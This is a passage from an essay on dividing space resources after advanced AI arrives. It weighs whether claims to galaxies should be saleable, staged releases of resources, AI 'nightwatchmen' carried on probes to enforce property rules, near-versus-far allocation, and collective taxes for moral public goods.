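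Some readers of the plan doubt that most people would sell their part of the universe, even if they cared only slightly about it. If nobody accepted less than $1 million, all of today's wealth would buy out only 500 million people, about 6% of the population. This objection is reasonable for Americans in Plan A, who would hardly notice another $60,000, but it is weaker for everyone else. With one year's dividend of $1 million, an American could offer ten people abroad the equivalent of ten years of those people's dividends each. Accepting would not be a mistake for anyone who wanted a better house now more than a galaxy in a billion years.

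The prospect of such sales could do harm long before anyone owned a galaxy. If people expect their wealth when AGI arrives to fix their position forever, they have a strong reason to get rich quickly and to fight any safety rule that might delay them. The supplement similarly warns that people who expect the future to go to whoever has the most bargaining power will spend the crucial years competing for position.

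### Shares that nobody can sell

The simplest way to prevent this is to make the shares inalienable, so that people keep their claim to space for life and cannot sell it, pledge it as security or lease it for a thousand years. Many countries already have similar rules. People can't sell their kidneys or, in the United States, sign away their right to Social Security payments, and no one can sell themselves into slavery, even willingly. If a share of space is really a share of future life, it should arguably be protected in the same way.

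The rule also forbids trades that both sides want. Suppose Tomas has no interest in space and would love a house on the coast, while Mira owns such a house but cares far more about her search for proofs. Tomas values his galaxies at 1 and the house at 10 on his own scale, and Mira values the house at 5 and his galaxies at 100 on hers. Both would be much better off if they swapped, but the ban prevents it. When there are billions of people like Tomas, the ban can waste a great deal.

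A defender of the ban might reply that Tomas would find some use for his galaxies, such as having robots mine them and send the output home. That works for nearby stars, but about nine tenths of the galaxies within reach are so distant that nothing sent from them could ever get back to Earth. Tomas could only give those galaxies to a cause, populate them with people he would never meet, or leave them unused.

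The ban would also be hard to enforce. Mira could give Tomas the house, and he could then promise, as a favour, to run her proof search in his galaxy while keeping his title to it. To stop this, an AI would have to examine gifts and friendships as well as contracts. A rule against all leases would also eliminate the rent that makes an equal share of sunlight valuable to someone who has no rocket.

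There are several options between letting people sell their claims freely and banning sales completely. The supplement discusses making people wait before they can sell, though it calls this somewhat paternalistic. A wait would give people time to learn what their claims were worth, but once it was over, the poorest would still have the most reason to sell. Altman's rule for his fund seems more promising. It lets people spend each year's income but not the income of later years, so anyone who regrets a bargain gets new income the following January. Another possibility is to let people exchange space only for other space. Tomas couldn't get his house, but someone could trade two distant galaxies for a nearby star they preferred, and everyone would still have some space.

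### Releasing the resources in stages

An AI could also hold back most of the resources for later. The Space Governance Plan considers distributing 10% of space resources immediately, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium, and so on. People born later would then receive something, and each round could correct the mistakes of the one before, whereas a mistake in first dividing inalienable shares would last as long as the shares do.

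One critic of the Epilogue suggests dividing by distance instead. If politics requires the first allocation to favour people who are already rich, it would cover only the first 1,000 light years, and some later competition or civic process would allocate each further shell of 1,000 light years. The first allocation would then be a tiny share of the total, because the second shell has seven times the volume of the first, the third has nineteen times, and we can reach more than 16 million shells. Yet the first shell holds roughly 10 million stars, fewer than one for every 800 people now alive, so the contest for it could still be fierce.

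The reachable region shrinks so slowly that waiting would lose very little of it over any period that governments plan for. But if the gaps between the rounds kept growing tenfold, the tenth and last share would arrive after ten billion years. By then, most of the galaxies now reachable would be too far away to reach, unless somebody had already sent probes to hold them.

A bigger problem is that earlier winners might dominate later rounds. Someone who spent her first share on making herself smarter, or on a million loyal copies of herself, would start the next competition with an advantage. The rounds would need to handicap people who already had a lot, and those people would be well placed to argue against the handicap.

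The early period is also when a single country or company could pull far ahead by taking resources meant for later stages, which would defeat a staged release. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, whoever first controlled resources in space could have a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun, and could outgrow every rival without using force. The essay therefore favours delaying large-scale extraction and settlement, and restricting attempts to seize resources beyond Earth.

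### Who would stop a distant colony from taking more?

If one colony seizes a galaxy from another, millions of years may pass before anyone else hears about it, and it isn't obvious who should respond. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) concludes that enforcement must travel with the settlers. It develops the Space Governance Plan's suggestion that every probe sent to another star carry a superintelligent AI to stop the colony from taking what belongs to others. "Nightwatchman" comes from Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and their property.

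In this scheme, the nightwatchman would always be stronger than anyone in the colony. It would require every probe to carry a copy of the nightwatchman. It would also prevent settlers from racing to grab distant resources, since each side might waste the energy of whole stars to make its probes slightly faster. The nightwatchman would also have to stop anyone from creating suffering on an astronomical scale or setting off a physical catastrophe that spread at the speed of light, if physics allows such a thing. It could take new instructions from legitimate authorities, such as a further prohibition that everyone voted for.

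The case for acting in advance depends on the number of settlements. If a billion galaxies each had a million settled star systems, a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster per system would still mean about a thousand disasters.

Forethought acknowledges that a mistake in the rules could last forever. Building all the nightwatchmen alike could spread one flaw to every colony, but varying their designs would make some more likely to fail. The nightwatchmen would also need to watch every large factory and computer closely, though they might limit this by switching themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. The proposal's supporters would probably oppose it if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would stick to their narrow task.

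A further worry is that a nightwatchman would protect whatever division of resources was in place when it set out. It would keep equal claims equal for billions of years if nobody could sell them. But if Mira had bought half the sky for the price of some beach houses, it would defend her title just as reliably against the great-grandchildren of everyone who had sold it to her.

### Giving the near stars and the far ones to different people

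People don't all want the same parts of the universe, so one proposal is to divide it by location. The essay *The Stratified Utopia* describes a future in which ordinary human values govern the resources near Earth, while people with stranger or more expansive aims get the distant galaxies. Most of what people ordinarily want, such as homes, families, familiar landscapes and long lives, would fit easily into a small region around the Sun. Someone who wants as many happy minds or mathematical proofs as possible mostly cares how many there are, not where they are.

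Suppose Mira and Tomas have the Sun and a billion other stars. Tomas cares only about what happens around the Sun, and Mira cares only about the total energy she gets. If they split every star in half, each gets half of what they want. If Tomas takes the Sun and Mira takes the rest, he gets everything he wants and she gets all but a billionth of the energy. Neither would want to swap. They gained in the same way when he took the land and she took the computing.

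A market could bring this about on its own if people could trade nearby claims for distant ones. A complete ban on sales would prevent it, which is one reason to let people trade space for space even if nobody may sell space for money.

The idea doesn't help when two people each want the largest possible total of something different. Nor does it satisfy people who care about others wherever they are. Someone who thinks torture is wrong everywhere can't be content with the Solar System while a person in a distant galaxy does as he likes, so she would also want the nightwatchman's prohibitions. And if Tomas or his children developed wider ambitions after a thousand years, the universe would already have gone to people who wanted it sooner.

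People who are far apart can also trade favours. In an example from Forethought, Earl on Earth agrees to spend some of his resources on hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy in the Andromeda galaxy runs copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running hedonium may look the same as one running copies of Earl, so Earl can't tell whether Andy is cheating. By the time news of any cheating reached him, Earl could have kept his side of the bargain for 2 million years. They could trust the contract if a nightwatchman at each end checked the computers.

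### Paying together for what everyone values

The second idea concerns aims that people share. Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they pay, as with street lighting. A moral public good is one that people value because they think it is right. For example, if nobody lives in misery, everyone who wanted that is satisfied, including those who contributed nothing.

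Suppose 1,000 people each have 100 units of energy, and each would get a benefit of about 1 from the last unit they spend on themselves. They also all care a little about relieving suffering, and each unit anyone spends on that is worth 0.01 to every one of them. Nobody gives anything, because a person who gave a unit on their own would lose about 1 and gain 0.01.

If each of them pays one unit, all of them lose about 1 and gain 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. Everybody comes out about 9 ahead, judged by her own values. More generally, when N people each pay a unit and each unit is worth b to every one of them, they all gain if

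N × b > 1

where the last unit they would have spent on themselves is worth 1. The larger the group, the less each person needs to care.

Suppose each person's benefit from x units of her own is 100 ln x, which makes the hundredth unit worth about 1. As she gives up more units, those she has left become more valuable to her. When she has 10 left, the last one is worth 10, which is also what she gains when everyone gives up one more. All 1,000 people would therefore vote for a tax of 90% and consider themselves far better off for it, though none of them would donate a single unit alone.

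Equal shares therefore have a drawback. If Mira owned all 100,000 units, she would gain so little from the last ones that she would keep 10,000 and voluntarily spend 90,000 on relieving suffering. If the stock were divided equally among people who cared about suffering as much as she does, but they had no way to act together, they would spend nothing on relieving it. With the tax, they would spend the same 90,000, and everyone would have something to live on. Someone would have to collect the tax from billions of owners scattered across galaxies, and Forethought tentatively gives that job to the nightwatchmen too.

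Real groups disagree about morality, which makes the tax harder to justify. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people don't care about suffering elsewhere. Taxing everyone makes those 300 poorer for the sake of other people's convictions. The other 700 could exempt them and still benefit, since each of the 700 would give up 1 unit and gain the equivalent of 7. But then anyone who does care has a reason to say she doesn't, because she can keep her units and still benefit from what the others give. One possible solution is to check people's answers against brain scans and charge them more when the two don't match, as Krajbich and colleagues did.
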